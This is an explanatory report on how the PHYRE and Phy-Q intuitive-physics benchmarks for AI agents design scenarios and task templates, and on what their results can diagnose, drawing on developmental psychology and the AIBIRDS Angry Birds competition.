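# Benchmarks for intuitive physics in AI agents: how task templates are designed and what they test

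## What a physical-reasoning benchmark for agents is

A physical-reasoning benchmark for agents is a standard set of puzzles in a simulated world, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system handles everyday physics. In this literature, an *agent* is a system that observes a situation and chooses an action in it, rather than only answering questions. In each puzzle, the agent acts, for example by dropping a ball or launching a projectile at a block. A physics engine (software that calculates how objects move and collide) then simulates the result, and the agent solves the puzzle if the result meets a stated goal.

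These benchmarks test *intuitive physics*, the quick, approximate, everyday sense of how objects fall, roll, collide and support one another. People use it, without equations, when they slide a glass away from the edge of a table.

Psychologists studied this ability long before there were benchmarks for it. In the early 1980s, Michael McCloskey and colleagues found that many adults hold false but systematic beliefs about motion. Some expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, and some expect an object that a walking person drops to fall straight down. Later researchers modelled the same ability as a rough mental simulation, run forward from an uncertain impression of the scene. On either account, people use a simplified physics that is accurate enough for most household tasks.

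Infants cannot explain what they expect, so experimenters show them possible and impossible events and time how long they look. They interpret a longer look at the impossible event as surprise. According to *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), this research has found that infants grasp a few days after birth that objects are solid, and within their first year that hidden objects still exist and that things need support to stay up.

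Researchers usually test physical reasoning in animals with food puzzles. Rooks, for example, will drop stones into a tube of water until a floating worm comes within reach. In another kind of puzzle, the animal must get food out of an apparatus without letting it drop into a trap. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008) gave great apes two of these trap puzzles based on the same principle. The apes solved both but showed no evidence of transferring what they learned from one to the other. In *PHYRE*, Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) cite this result as a sign that robust generalization may set humans apart from other species, and they built their benchmark around the same concern. An agent that solves a puzzle may have understood it or learned a trick that works only there, and researchers cannot tell which until they test it on a different puzzle based on the same principle.

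### Judging a scene and acting in it

In the benchmarks this report covers, an agent receives a scene and a goal and must act to change the scene so that the goal is met. Many other tests of physical understanding in machines require only a judgement, such as predicting from a picture whether a stack of blocks will topple or deciding whether the events in a video could really happen.

Tests of judgement and tests of action are not interchangeable. A judgement often has only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time, whereas an action comes from a continuous range of possibilities. Bakhtin and colleagues estimate that even after reasonable rounding of positions and sizes, an agent in their simpler puzzles has about a million actions to choose from. Xue and colleagues also point to work by Girdhar and colleagues on PHYRE, in which models that predicted motion more accurately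 did not necessarily choose better actions.

Failures in tests of action are harder to interpret, however. An agent that fails may have misunderstood the physics, misread the picture, or had the right idea but acted slightly inaccurately. That last kind of error is less likely when the agent only has to make a judgement about a falling tower, and much of the design work described in later sections aims to remove it from tests of action too.

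### The world of PHYRE

PHYRE, short for "physical reasoning", came from Facebook AI Research. Its scenes are two-dimensional, with constant gravity and a little friction, and contain a few kinds of rigid shapes, mainly balls and bars. Black bodies are static, so they stay in place when hit, while movable bodies, which come in other colours, fall and collide. The simulation is deterministic, so the same action in the same scene always has the same result.

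A puzzle consists of a starting arrangement and a goal, which is always for one particular body to touch another for at least three seconds. The agent acts once per attempt, before anything moves. In half of the puzzle designs it adds one ball, choosing the ball's position and radius, and in the other half it adds two. The simulator rejects a ball that overlaps another body or sticks out of the world, and does not count the placement as an attempt. After a valid placement, the simulator runs until the bodies meet the goal or time runs out, and the agent cannot intervene. The agent then receives a *reward*, the feedback on its action, which here records only success or failure. After a failure the world resets and the agent may try again, with images of the failed attempt to learn from.

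In an easy puzzle of this kind, invented here from PHYRE's standard parts, a green ball rests on a raised black platform above a purple floor. A black wall closes off the platform's left end, and the right end is open. The goal is for the green ball to touch the floor. A person quickly sees that the ball has to go off the right-hand edge. The agent can't push it directly, so it places a red ball in the air, slightly to the left of the green one. When the simulator starts, the red ball drops, strikes the green ball on its upper left side and drives it to the right. The green ball rolls off the edge, lands on the floor and stays there for three seconds, and the attempt succeeds. If the agent had placed the red ball slightly to the right of the green one, it would have knocked the green ball towards the wall, and the attempt would probably have failed.

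### The world of Phy-Q

Phy-Q, from a group at the Australian National University, is set in the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at green pigs. The game's developer, Rovio, has not released the source code, so Xue and colleagues used a clone that other researchers had written for experiments. Like PHYRE's world, this one is two-dimensional and deterministic, but it has more in it. Blocks come in wood, ice and stone, which differ in density, bounciness and friction, and each material comes in twelve shapes. Birds, pigs and blocks have *health points*, which collisions reduce, and an object breaks and disappears when its health points reach zero. Larger pigs have more health points. Platforms are dark brown and never move or break.

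Breakable objects make the force of a collision important. In PHYRE, a body can only move or stay put, but in Phy-Q, a hard enough hit removes a block from the scene and may bring down whatever it was holding up.

For each shot the agent chooses a release point, the spot to which it pulls the bird back before letting go, which sets the direction and speed of the launch. Some birds also have a power that the agent can trigger in mid-flight by "tapping" the bird at a time it chooses. The yellow bird accelerates, the blue one splits into three, the white one drops an explosive egg and the black one explodes. Powers are used in only one of the fifteen groups of puzzles, the one about steering objects in flight, and in the others the agent chooses only the release point. The agent passes if it destroys every pig with the birds provided. Unlike a PHYRE agent, it may have several birds, and so several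 actions, in a single attempt.

In one of the simpler Phy-Q puzzles, the slingshot is on the left, a pig is somewhere to its right, and a round block is higher up. Xue and colleagues' solution is to make the block fall onto the pig. The agent aims at the block, using a planning module supplied with the game that calculates flight paths and helps it find a release point. The bird on the slingshot is red, which means it has no power to activate by tapping. It hits the block and knocks it loose, and the block drops onto the pig. If the collision uses up the pig's health points, the pig vanishes and the agent passes. If the block rolls off somewhere else, the pig survives, and the agent fails once the birds run out.

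### Scenario, template and task

That puzzle is one of many, which the designers organise into three levels, from broadest to most specific. A *scenario* is a kind of physical situation that the benchmark tests. This puzzle belongs to the falling scenario, in which an object has to fall onto a target. A *template* is a hand-made puzzle design within a scenario. The falling scenario has five templates. One calls for a round block to fall onto a pig, as above, another uses a square block, and a third has two round blocks and two pigs. A *task* is one concrete puzzle with its own object positions. A program generates 100 tasks from each template by moving objects within limits that the designer has set.

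Phy-Q has 15 scenarios, 75 templates and 7,500 tasks. The templates in a scenario share a general solution idea, which Xue and colleagues call a *strategic physical rule*. PHYRE has 50 templates, 25 for one ball and 25 for two, and 5,000 tasks. It does not group its templates into scenarios, which greatly affects what its results can show about an agent.

### Random, heuristic and learning agents

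Researchers test several kinds of agent on these tasks. A *random agent*, which picks its actions by chance, provides a baseline, since any agent that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful. The number of attempts it needs also indicates how difficult a task is. Bakhtin and colleagues designed their puzzles so that a random agent needs on average no more than 10,000 attempts to solve a one-ball task and no more than 100,000 for a two-ball task.

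A *heuristic agent* follows rules written by its programmers. The simplest one in the Phy-Q experiments, Pig Shooter, chooses a pig at random and fires straight at it. Another, Bambirds, chooses from nine strategies, including setting off a domino effect and hitting blocks that hold up heavy objects. These agents do not train on the puzzles, so any physical insight they have comes from their programmers.

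A *learning agent* improves by training on tasks. Most of the learning agents here use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. The standard example is the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to succeed. To train theirs, Bakhtin and colleagues ran 100,000 random ball placements on every training task and recorded which ones worked. From these records the network learned to estimate a placement's chance of success from a picture of the scene. On a new task the agent rates 10,000 candidate placements and tries them in order, best first. The version that Xue and colleagues trained rates 180 launch angles, with the slingshot at full stretch, and shoots at the one with the highest estimate. This training doesn't require the network to form a concept of gravity or weight, only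 to make accurate estimates on the training tasks. The benchmarks are meant to test whether that amounts to understanding.

A much cruder learning agent in PHYRE ranks random placements by how many training tasks each solved and tries them again in that order. On puzzles from unfamiliar templates, it ignores the scene.

The two groups differ somewhat over hand-written rules. Bakhtin and colleagues discourage agents with extensive rules specific to PHYRE, and they think an agent that secretly runs the real simulator before answering violates the benchmark's spirit. Xue and colleagues also discourage rules that apply only to Angry Birds, but they include four heuristic agents in their main comparison. Such agents were readily available because programmers had been writing Angry Birds agents for a competition for almost a decade.

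### The AIBIRDS competition

The competition, AIBIRDS, began in 2012. Jochen Renz, who is also one of the Phy-Q researchers, writes in *AIBIRDS* that its aim is an agent that plays Angry Birds at least as well as the best human players. The event has mostly taken place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Entrants' programs must solve unseen levels within a time limit, according to the overview *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018). Heuristic agents have generally done better in the competition than agents that use deep learning. Datalab won in 2014 and 2015, Bambirds in 2016 and 2019, and Eagle's Wing in 2017 and 2018. The Phy-Q experiments include all three.

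Xue and colleagues write that in 2016 forecasters expected AI to overtake people at Angry Birds within about four years, but it did not. The competition's organisers, quoted in the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022), say that the best agents were well short of good human players and that no deep-learning agent had yet reached the semi-finals. Xue and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the competition's levels, which usually combine several physical situations, so a programmer whose agent loses cannot easily tell which one it failed to handle. Phy-Q tests each scenario separately and is meant to show which ones an agent fails.

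AIBIRDS, usually held at IJCAI, last appeared on the conference's programme in August 2023. IJCAI (2023) listed a standard track and a novelty track, in which the organisers introduce new objects or change the properties of familiar ones during the competition, and agents must notice the change and adapt. AIBIRDS is missing from the conference's lists for the three years since, *Challenges and Competitions* (2024), *Competitions and Challenges* (2025) and *Competitions* (2026). It may have continued elsewhere, since the organisers used other conferences in 2012 and 2014.

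*DeepPHY* (2025) includes 34 levels from the first chapter of Rovio's commercial Angry Birds and tests vision-language models, general-purpose AI systems that take in both images and text. The models work from a screenshot and have to launch the birds in a sensible order. The 2021 and 2022 findings that humans outperformed agents concern older agents, nearly all of them built or trained specifically for Angry Birds, so they are weak evidence of how vision-language models would perform.

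## Which physical scenarios are tested, and how they are chosen

Phy-Q uses fifteen scenarios, each chosen to test a different aspect of an agent's skill, physical understanding and planning. For each scenario, the table lists the solution idea its templates share, the background the designers drew on, and the number of templates.

| Scenario | Solution idea | Background | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
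| 1. Single force | Hit the pig once | Direct forces | 5 |
| 2. Multiple forces | Hit the pig several times | Direct forces | 5 |
| 3. Rolling | Roll a round object along a surface into the pig | Infancy | 6 |
| 4. Falling | Make an object drop onto the pig | Infancy | 5 |
| 5. Sliding | Slide an object that is not round into the pig | Infancy | 5 |
| 6. Bouncing | Bounce the bird off a surface to reach the pig | Infancy | 6 |
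| 7. Relative weight | Move the object that has the right weight | Later infancy | 5 |
| 8. Relative height | Move the object that has the right height | Later infancy | 4 |
| 9. Relative width | Use the object that fits the gap, or the gap that fits the bird | Later infancy | 4 |
| 10. Shape difference | Move or destroy the object with the right shape | Later infancy | 4 |
| 11. Non-greedy actions | Take the less rewarding shot first, so that the other pigs stay within reach | Robotics | 5 |
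| 12. Structural analysis | Hit the spot that makes the structure collapse | Later infancy | 6 |
| 13. Clearing paths | Open a route to the pig, then use it | Robotics | 5 |
| 14. Adequate timing | Shoot again within a limited time | Robotics | 2 |
| 15. Manoeuvring | Trigger the bird's power at the right point in its flight | Robotics | 8 |

### Where the scenarios come from

Xue and colleagues start with the simplest action a player can take, hitting the target directly. They then add four kinds of motion, including rolling and bouncing, that people learn to reason about in infancy. The next scenarios cover weight, height, width, shape and stability, which infants typically master later. The last four require an agent to clear obstacles, act at the right moment, guide objects carefully and sometimes accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later, because a robot needs these skills to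 work safely and efficiently among people.

Phy-Q's fifteen scenarios had already appeared in *Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Angry Birds benchmark with 65 templates. *Hi-Phy* called them "capabilities" and gave some of them different names, such as "tool usage" for manoeuvring. It included non-greedy actions because some reinforcement learning algorithms settle for a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best one available, whereas Phy-Q presents the same scenario as a demand that robots face. Since the justification changed but the scenario did not, the research behind each scenario is better read as a reason for including it than as the source it was derived from.

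### The developmental evidence

For relative weight, the designers cite an experiment with 72 children aged two to five, reported in *Preschool physics* (Wang, Williamson and Meltzoff, 2018). An adult showed each child two objects that looked identical, one heavy and one light, and the child chose one to produce an effect. In one task the heavy object slid down a ramp and knocked a toy duck loose, and in another it tipped a balance. In the last task, building a tower on a sponge platform, the child had to choose the light object because the heavy one fell through. Two-year-olds did better than chance only on the ramp task, three-year-olds on the ramp and balance tasks, and four- and five-year-olds on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that children do not come to understand weight all at once.

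The children in that experiment held the objects and could feel which was heavier, whereas a Phy-Q player has to infer weight from size and material. Evidence that infants can make such an inference is mixed. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which 11-month-olds seemed to expect a large object to knock a stationary one further than a small object would. But in the experiments of *Perception of Size and Mass Relationships of Moving and Stationary Object* (2023), infants of 10 to 11 months did not look longer at collisions in which the distance travelled was wrong for the objects' sizes.

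The relative height scenario comes from a 1991 study by Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos (illustrated in Macmillan's textbook figure *Testing Object Permanence in Babies*). Infants aged three and a half months watched a short carrot and a tall carrot pass behind a panel with a window in it. Neither carrot appeared in the window, and the infants looked longer at the tall one, which should have been visible.

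Later experiments showed how narrow this ability is. In one, described in Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* (2004), an experimenter lowered a tall object either behind or into a container that was too short to hide it, until only the knob on top showed. Infants of four and a half months noticed that something was wrong when the object went behind the container, but infants did not notice when it went inside until about seven and a half months. They did not notice a tall object vanishing under a short cover until about twelve months. Baillargeon concludes that infants learn about height separately for each kind of event. Hi-Phy's "relative height" scenario instead assumes a single idea of height that carries over from one template to another. Hi-Phy cites the container experiment in support of this scenario, although the experiment's main finding was the lack of transfer.

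For the structural analysis scenario, Xue and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Wilcox and Chapa as evidence about stability, but *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009) describes it as research on pattern and colour. The study tested whether infants notice that the object coming out from behind a narrow screen looks different from the one that went in, so it does not support the scenario. Infants do reason about support, however, and Xue and colleagues cite relevant studies of it elsewhere in their paper, so the scenario itself has a basis in infancy research.

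Researchers also disagree about how to interpret infants' looking times. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) measured pupil size instead, and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. The exact ages don't matter for Phy-Q, which does not claim that agents should learn in the same order as infants. Together, the studies support the idea that young children reason about weight, height and width, but they give little reason to think that reasoning about each one is a single ability.

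### Overlaps and gaps

The scenarios overlap. All five relative weight templates are solved by rolling, sliding or dropping something. In template 7.3, the third of the five, the player has to roll the smaller and lighter of two round blocks into the pig, and in template 7.1 the player has to pick the block of the right weight to drop. In template 8.2, from the relative height scenario, the bird has to bounce before it hits the tallest block and sets off a domino effect.

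The scenarios overlap because the list sorts tasks in several ways at once. Rolling and falling are kinds of motion, weight and height are properties that decide which object to use, and clearing a path is a step in a plan, so one task can involve all of these. The rules for the property scenarios are also vaguer than the others. For example, "move the object with the correct height" doesn't specify which height is correct, whereas "roll a round object into the target" specifies the action. In template 8.1, the player must topple the block on the taller support. In 8.4, the right choice is the block on the shorter support, because the taller support is too high to let its block fall through the gap. Agents train on 8.1 and are tested on 8.4, so an agent that learned to prefer the taller support would do badly.

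Two of the scenarios, non-greedy actions and adequate timing, test planning at least as much as physics. In template 11.5, a non-greedy task, two pigs sit on a round block above a third pig. The greedy shot destroys the upper two, but then the block rolls down and closes the entrance to the lower one, so the player has to deal with the lower pig first. This takes some physics to foresee the rolling block, but the player also has to think of looking ahead. In one of the adequate timing tasks, the player sets two balls rolling and then has to knock out a prop after the first ball has passed it but before the second arrives. Human volunteers in the Phy-Q study had their lowest average pass rate on non-greedy actions and their second lowest on adequate timing, where they also thought longest. It is unclear from these results whether the difficulty lay in predicting the motion or in planning around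 it.

Some basic abilities are not tested at all. Xue and colleagues name four that they might add: object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist), shape constancy, spatiotemporal continuity (knowing that objects follow unbroken paths) and causality. Most of these are hard to test in a game that shows the player the whole scene from the start. IntPhys, which tests several of them, uses videos instead. The relative height scenario is based on a study of object permanence, but the designers kept only the part about height.

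To check that the list covers the scenarios that come up in Angry Birds, Xue and colleagues ran four heuristic agents on levels from the 2021 AIBIRDS competition. The agents ranked in the same order as on Phy-Q, so the researchers infer that the competition's levels often involve the same scenarios. This is weak evidence, because there were only four agents and two of them passed the same share of competition levels. A generally better agent would also probably do better on both sets even if they shared few scenarios.

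### Hi-Phy's ordered hierarchy

Some of the overlap was deliberate. Hi-Phy arranges its fifteen capabilities in three levels. Relative weight builds on rolling, which belongs to a lower level, so a relative weight task that involves rolling is expected.

At level one, an agent learns what a direct force does to an object. Xue and colleagues write this as a function that takes an object and the force on it and returns whether the object is moved, not moved or destroyed. At level two, the agent learns how movable objects move, and a second function returns whether a force makes such an object roll, fall, slide or bounce. Level three contains the other nine capabilities, which Xue and colleagues list without giving a function. They claim that an agent needs the capabilities at lower levels to acquire those at higher ones, but can learn the capabilities within a level independently of one another.

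Three results suggest that the tasks get harder from level one to level three. A deep Q-network trained on one template at a time learned fastest on level one and slowest on level three. Twenty volunteers failed more often, needed more attempts and thought longer as the level rose. A random agent passed 5.24% of its attempts at level one, 4.85% at level two and 2.66% at level three.

These results show that level three is harder on average, but the gap between the lower two levels nearly closed with training. After 5,000 task attempts the network passed 37% of level-one tasks and 20% of level-two tasks. After 30,000 it passed 67% and 66%, against 52% at level three. But none of the three measurements tests whether the lower abilities are prerequisites for the higher ones. Long division is harder than spelling, for example, but doesn't require it. A direct test would train one agent on rolling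 and another on something unrelated, then compare how quickly each learned the relative weight tasks that involve rolling. The Hi-Phy experiments did not include such a comparison.

The templates of Phy-Q are also hard to reconcile with the claim that scenarios on the same level are independent. Hi-Phy puts shape difference, clearing paths and structural analysis on one level, but some solutions in the first two scenarios depend on destroying the blocks that hold something up, which is close to the idea of structural analysis.

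Phy-Q drops the ordering and presents its fifteen scenarios side by side, although Xue, Pinto and colleagues still sort them into the same three groups "for convenience" in the project's online repository. The paper also replaces the word "capability" with "scenario". This is a more modest claim, because a scenario describes a kind of situation and its solution, while a capability is a property of the agent that a test would have to establish.

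### What a low score can diagnose

The heuristic agents' results give some support to the designers' view that scenarios can show where an agent fails. Each agent uses the same program in every scenario, so its scores can be compared across scenarios, and they match what is known about its rules. Datalab and Eagle's Wing both have a rule for rolling round objects, and they have the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario. Bambirds leads in falling and in clearing paths. It analyses the spatial relations between blocks and pigs, and it is the only one of the four heuristic agents with a rule about blocks that protect pigs. Xue and colleagues offered these explanations after seeing the results, but the rules existed before the tasks did.

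It is harder to tell why a learning agent fails, because the researchers trained a separate agent for each scenario. The network tested on relative weight was trained only on relative weight templates. If it fails, it may be unable to roll a block at all, or it may not connect a block's size with its weight. A good result in the rolling scenario would not show which, because it would come from a different network.

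Other failures have little to do with physics. The deep Q-network controls only the launch angle, so it cannot choose when to trigger a bird's power, which is the skill that the manoeuvring scenario tests. The adequate timing scenario has only two templates. The agent trains on one and is tested on the other, so a low score could reflect a peculiarity of a single puzzle. People's low scores can also be ambiguous. The volunteers solved the smallest share of relative weight tasks within five attempts, yet they spent only an average amount of time thinking about them, and Xue and colleagues suspect that some acted on a wrong first impression.

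Developmental psychologists have also had to separate what a subject knows from what it can do. Jean Piaget noticed that infants under eight months do not search for an object they have watched someone hide, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Baillargeon and colleagues point out that searching also requires an infant to plan and carry out a reach, which it may be unable to do even if it knows the object exists. Researchers responded with looking-time tests, which require no reaching. A benchmark for agents has to keep the action and can only make it easier, as Phy-Q does with its flight-planning module.

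A developer can use a low score in one Phy-Q scenario to decide what to investigate next. To find the cause, the developer would have to compare the agent's results on tasks that differ in only one respect, such as two rolling tasks where only one requires choosing between a heavy and a light block.

### With or without labels

The alternative, used in PHYRE, is not to sort tasks into scenarios. Bakhtin and colleagues want a single model that can solve a wide range of tasks, and they stress that all the tasks obey the same physics, however different they look. On that view, an agent that understands collisions and gravity should be able to solve a puzzle without having it classified as "rolling" first.

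Failures on PHYRE's harder test are difficult to interpret, because agents face templates they did not see in training, and the training templates may not have covered the physical idea they need. Xue and colleagues object that a poor result may come from an unlucky split of the templates into training and test sets, not from poor reasoning. PHYRE's own results suggest that the split matters a great deal. Bakhtin and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten different splits. On one-ball puzzles, the deep Q-network's score out of 100 had a standard deviation of 9.7 points when the test templates were new, compared with 1.1 when they were familiar. Averaging over ten splits reduces the role of luck in the overall score, but it does not show which ideas the agent lacked.

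Designers can use labels to make sure that the training tasks contain the idea the test tasks require, and to compare agents with people on one kind of problem at a time. Physion, which tests prediction from videos, sorts its material into eight scenarios for similar reasons.

Labels also have drawbacks. When every training task in a scenario has the same solution idea, the agent never has to work out which idea applies, as people constantly do in an ordinary Angry Birds level or in a kitchen. A label also reflects how the designer expects someone to solve a task, but any shot that destroys the pigs solves it.

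Most of these drawbacks come from giving each template exactly one label and training agents on one label at a time, and neither is necessary. Researchers could label template 7.3 as both rolling and relative weight, then compare it with tasks that involve only rolling. They could also label PHYRE's templates and use the labels only to analyse results, while still training agents on a mixture of tasks.

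## Task templates and the physical rule behind each one

PHYRE and Phy-Q both generate their tasks from hand-made templates, but they differ in what the tasks of a template must have in common.

In PHYRE, Bakhtin and colleagues define a template as a set of related tasks that a program produces by varying features such as the positions of the bodies. The tasks in a template share a basic layout and a goal, such as getting a green ball to touch a purple floor, but each task needs its own ball placement. Bakhtin and colleagues say that these tasks share "similar physical intuition and high-level strategy", but they do not write down the strategy for each template or say which other templates need the same one.

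In Phy-Q, Xue and colleagues require every template to be solvable by the *strategic physical rule* of its scenario, such as "roll a round object into the target". A Phy-Q designer therefore chooses a goal and a layout, as a PHYRE designer does, but also a way of reaching the goal that works in several different layouts.

Xue and colleagues define a high-level rule for each scenario and a more specific version of it for each template. In the rolling scenario, template 3.2 requires the player to roll a round block along a flat surface into a pig that the bird cannot reach directly, while template 3.4 requires the player to roll the bird itself. An agent that has learned to hit round blocks would know what to do in 3.2 but not in 3.4.

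A Phy-Q template is a saved game level with a set of constraints. The designer places objects in a level editor, as Xue, Pinto and colleagues explain in the project's online repository, then adds constraints by hand to the script that generates the tasks. For example, a constraint may require that a bird can hit one object directly but not another. Only the layout and these constraints enforce the physical rule, because the game checks whether the pigs are gone, not how the player destroyed them.

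*VisPhyWorld* (2026), which tests models by having them reconstruct videos of physical events as computer code, still uses "template" in the looser sense. Its templates are PHYRE-style scripts that sample objects' positions and sizes.

### Why the Phy-Q templates are hand-made

Xue and colleagues could not use existing programs that generate Angry Birds levels because these programs do not build levels around a physical rule. Some generate stable structures or adjust a level's difficulty, according to Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) in *Physics-Based Task Generation through Causal Sequence of Physical Interactions*. Others turn a hand-drawn sketch into a stack of blocks or produce levels meant to deceive AI agents. Such a generator can ensure that a structure stands, but not that the player has to roll something to win.

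Two of the Phy-Q researchers, Vimukthini Pinto and Chathura Gamage, designed the templates themselves, making two to eight for each scenario. Gamage and colleagues call this kind of work tedious because the designer has to make sure that a level is stable under gravity, that a player can solve it, and that it still works after the program moves its objects.

With so few templates, the shared rule can be hard to identify. Two templates test adequate timing. In 14.1, the player must wait until two balls have moved down a ramp before firing the second bird. In 14.2, the player must fire the second bird before a round block closes the path to the pig. A person can see that waiting in one and hurrying in the other are both about timing, but an agent that has met only one of them has little basis for inferring that rule.

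Manoeuvring has the most templates, with eight, two for each of the four birds with powers. Accelerating a bird and making it drop an egg require different physical predictions, so the scenario is closer to four small rules with two templates each.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the templates for seven sets of text-based questions about physical properties, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and the researchers checked them. Templates for agents take more work to check because a correct answer isn't enough. An Angry Birds template, for example, must also leave the player no easier way to win than using the physical rule it tests.

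### Three templates worked through

In each of these templates, the player can choose between at least two plausible shots, and the more tempting one fails.

Template 7.3, from the relative weight scenario, has a large round block and a small one, and the player has to roll one of them along a flat surface and a slope to reach the pig. Only the small block works, because the large one is too heavy for the bird to roll all the way. In two dimensions, a round block with twice the diameter of another has four times the area and, if both are made of the same material, four times the mass, so an equal push gives it only a quarter of the speed. The large block still looks like the better choice because it is easier to hit and would strike the pig harder. To find the solution without trial and error, the player has to infer the blocks' weights from their sizes and work out which one the bird can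 roll to the pig.

In template 8.4, from the relative height scenario, two rectangular blocks of different heights each have a square block on top. The player has to knock one of the square blocks through a gap and onto the pig to destroy it. The block on the shorter support is the right choice, because the taller support is too high for its block to fall through the gap. In template 8.1, the right choice is the block on the taller support, and a block that falls further lands harder. The player therefore has to picture the path of each block as it falls, as well as notice which support is taller.

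In template 11.5, the non-greedy task described earlier, the tempting shot destroys the two upper pigs with one bird, but it also makes a round block roll down and cut off access to the third pig. The player therefore has to destroy the third pig first.

This last template may present a different problem to a learning agent than to a person. A person is tempted by the chance to destroy two pigs with one bird. The deep Q-network in the Phy-Q experiments receives a reward of 1 for passing the task and 0 otherwise, so neither first shot brings an immediate reward. It still has to work out that its first shot determines whether the second can succeed.

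A template tests its physical rule only if agents can't solve it in a simpler way. One result suggests that the designers mostly blocked such shortcuts. Pig Shooter, the agent that fires straight at the pigs, did slightly worse than the random agent on the thirteen scenarios that come after single force and multiple forces. A direct shot is therefore rarely a solution in those scenarios, although there may be other unintended solutions.

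### Does one rule cover a whole scenario?

The fifteen rules vary in how much guidance they give a player. The rule for bouncing is that objects have to bounce off a surface to reach the target. It gives the motion and its purpose, but the player must still find the surface and the angle. The rule for structural analysis is to choose the correct target to make a structure unstable. It omits the hard part of the task, which is how to recognise that target.

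Xue and colleagues give all six structural analysis templates the same one-line solution, which is to shoot at the correct position to break the structure, whereas they describe the solutions of almost all the other templates individually. For template 12.3, they add that the player has to hit the structure's weak point and that a single shot elsewhere does not destroy both pigs, but they do not identify the weak point.

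Seven of the fifteen rules require the "correct" weight, height, width, shape, order, target or actions. In the shape difference scenario, as in relative height, the correct choice varies by template. In template 10.1, the player should hit the triangular block rather than the round one, because the triangle's edges can reach the pig. In 10.3, the player should hit the round block rather than the square one, because the round block can roll. These templates share the advice to pay attention to shape, but that isn't enough to solve the task.

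The relative width rule is vaguely worded, but its four templates all depend on whether an object is narrow enough to pass through an opening. In 9.1, the player uses this to choose the smaller ball, and in the other three to choose the wider opening. Rewording the rule as "an object must be narrower than the gap" would cover all four, and a player could apply it to a new layout. Relative height is harder to reword as a single rule because its templates seem to use two separate ideas. In 8.2 and 8.3, the player hits the tallest block to start a domino effect, while in 8.1 and 8.4 the player chooses between blocks on supports of different heights.

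The wording of the rules also differs between sources. In the paper, circular objects "have to be" rolled to a target, but in the project's repository they "can be". The repository's version is a physical fact that holds in any level. The paper's version means that the templates require rolling, which is false if a player can win another way.

### How general or narrow a rule can be

A useful rule for an Angry Birds template is specific enough to guide a shot but general enough to apply to more than one task. "Do whatever destroys the pigs" covers all 75 templates but doesn't help anyone choose a shot, while an exact launch angle for one task would fail as soon as a block moved. A reasonable test is whether someone who knows the rule but has never seen the template could use it to pick a shot.

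The heuristic agents offer a practical version of this test, because their programmers had to write rules that a computer could follow without having seen any Phy-Q tasks. Datalab's rule of shooting at round blocks passes, but "shoot at the correct position" would fail because the programmer would still have to define the correct position. Bambirds' more specific rule is to target blocks that support heavy objects. A program can apply that to an unfamiliar structure, though it will sometimes choose the wrong block.

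Studies of people suggest that they learn rules of roughly this size. In the three experiments of *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving*, people who worked on a series of related puzzles learned particular strategies, such as catapulting, supporting or launching an object, rather than simply getting better at predicting physics in general. They applied a strategy to a new puzzle only when the conditions for it were present, and they adjusted it for objects whose weights they had not directly experienced. Such a strategy therefore includes when to use it and how to adapt it, unlike the rule "choose the object with the correct weight".

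Liu, Mao and colleagues found in *Flexible Physical Problem Solving with Strategy Acquisition and Composition* that people learn abstract strategies and chain several of them to solve new tasks. This is a reason to keep each rule fairly small, since an agent that has learned separate rules for rolling and falling could combine them in a level that needs both.

*I-PHYRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 40 games in which the player removes blocks one at a time, with careful timing, so that every red ball drops into a hole. It trains agents on basic games about concepts such as support, seesaw and pendulum, then tests them on other games, including some that chain two basic games or merge two concepts. A concept such as "seesaw" is less specific than a strategic physical rule because it identifies a mechanism but not how to use it, which the player has to work out in each game.

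Rules can also become more precise with experience. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes the view that children learning about support first consider the amount of contact between an object and its base, and later the proportion of the object that is in contact. Both rules apply to any pair of objects, but the later one gives better predictions. The structural analysis scenario could use a similar rule, based on a feature of the structure that players can see.

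A rule that is too narrow may describe only a quirk of one template. In their earlier work on Hi-Phy, Xue and colleagues chose not to focus on how agents perform on new tasks from familiar templates, because a good result might reflect the template rather than the agent's ability, for instance if the solution is easy to find by exploration. PHYRE guards against an even narrower kind of success by requiring that no template have a "master solution", a single ball placement that solves nearly all of its tasks.

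Xue and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn rules at a useful level of generality through *explanation-based learning*. The agent would first explain why a solution worked, for example that the bird exerted enough force on the pig to destroy it. It would then form a candidate rule that includes only what the explanation needs, leaving out details such as the pig's position, and adopt the rule if it holds for a few more examples. None of the learning agents in the Phy-Q experiments works this way.

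### Rules as sequences of events

In 2023, two years after designing the Phy-Q templates, Gamage and Pinto proposed a more exact way to write the rules and a generator that needs no templates. Gamage and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks, including Phy-Q, do not justify why a task belongs to its class. They define a scenario as a chain of events with restrictions. In the rolling scenario, the bird hits a block, which rolls along a surface and destroys the pig by hitting it. The bird must not hit the pig directly, and the block must not fall on the way. A program then works out where the objects must be for this to happen, adjusts their positions by running the game's physics, and adds distracting objects.

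Gamage and colleagues wrote 16 such scenarios and generated 30 levels from each. They tested how often the method works without its final step, which checks that the intended shot succeeds. The intended shot still solved every level with a two-event chain and 82% of those with an eight-event chain. They also had an agent shoot at every movable block except the intended target. These shots solved the level in 12% of attempts on the shortest chains and 3% on the longest. This tests for only one kind of unintended solution, but it measures a problem that designers of hand-made templates might overlook.

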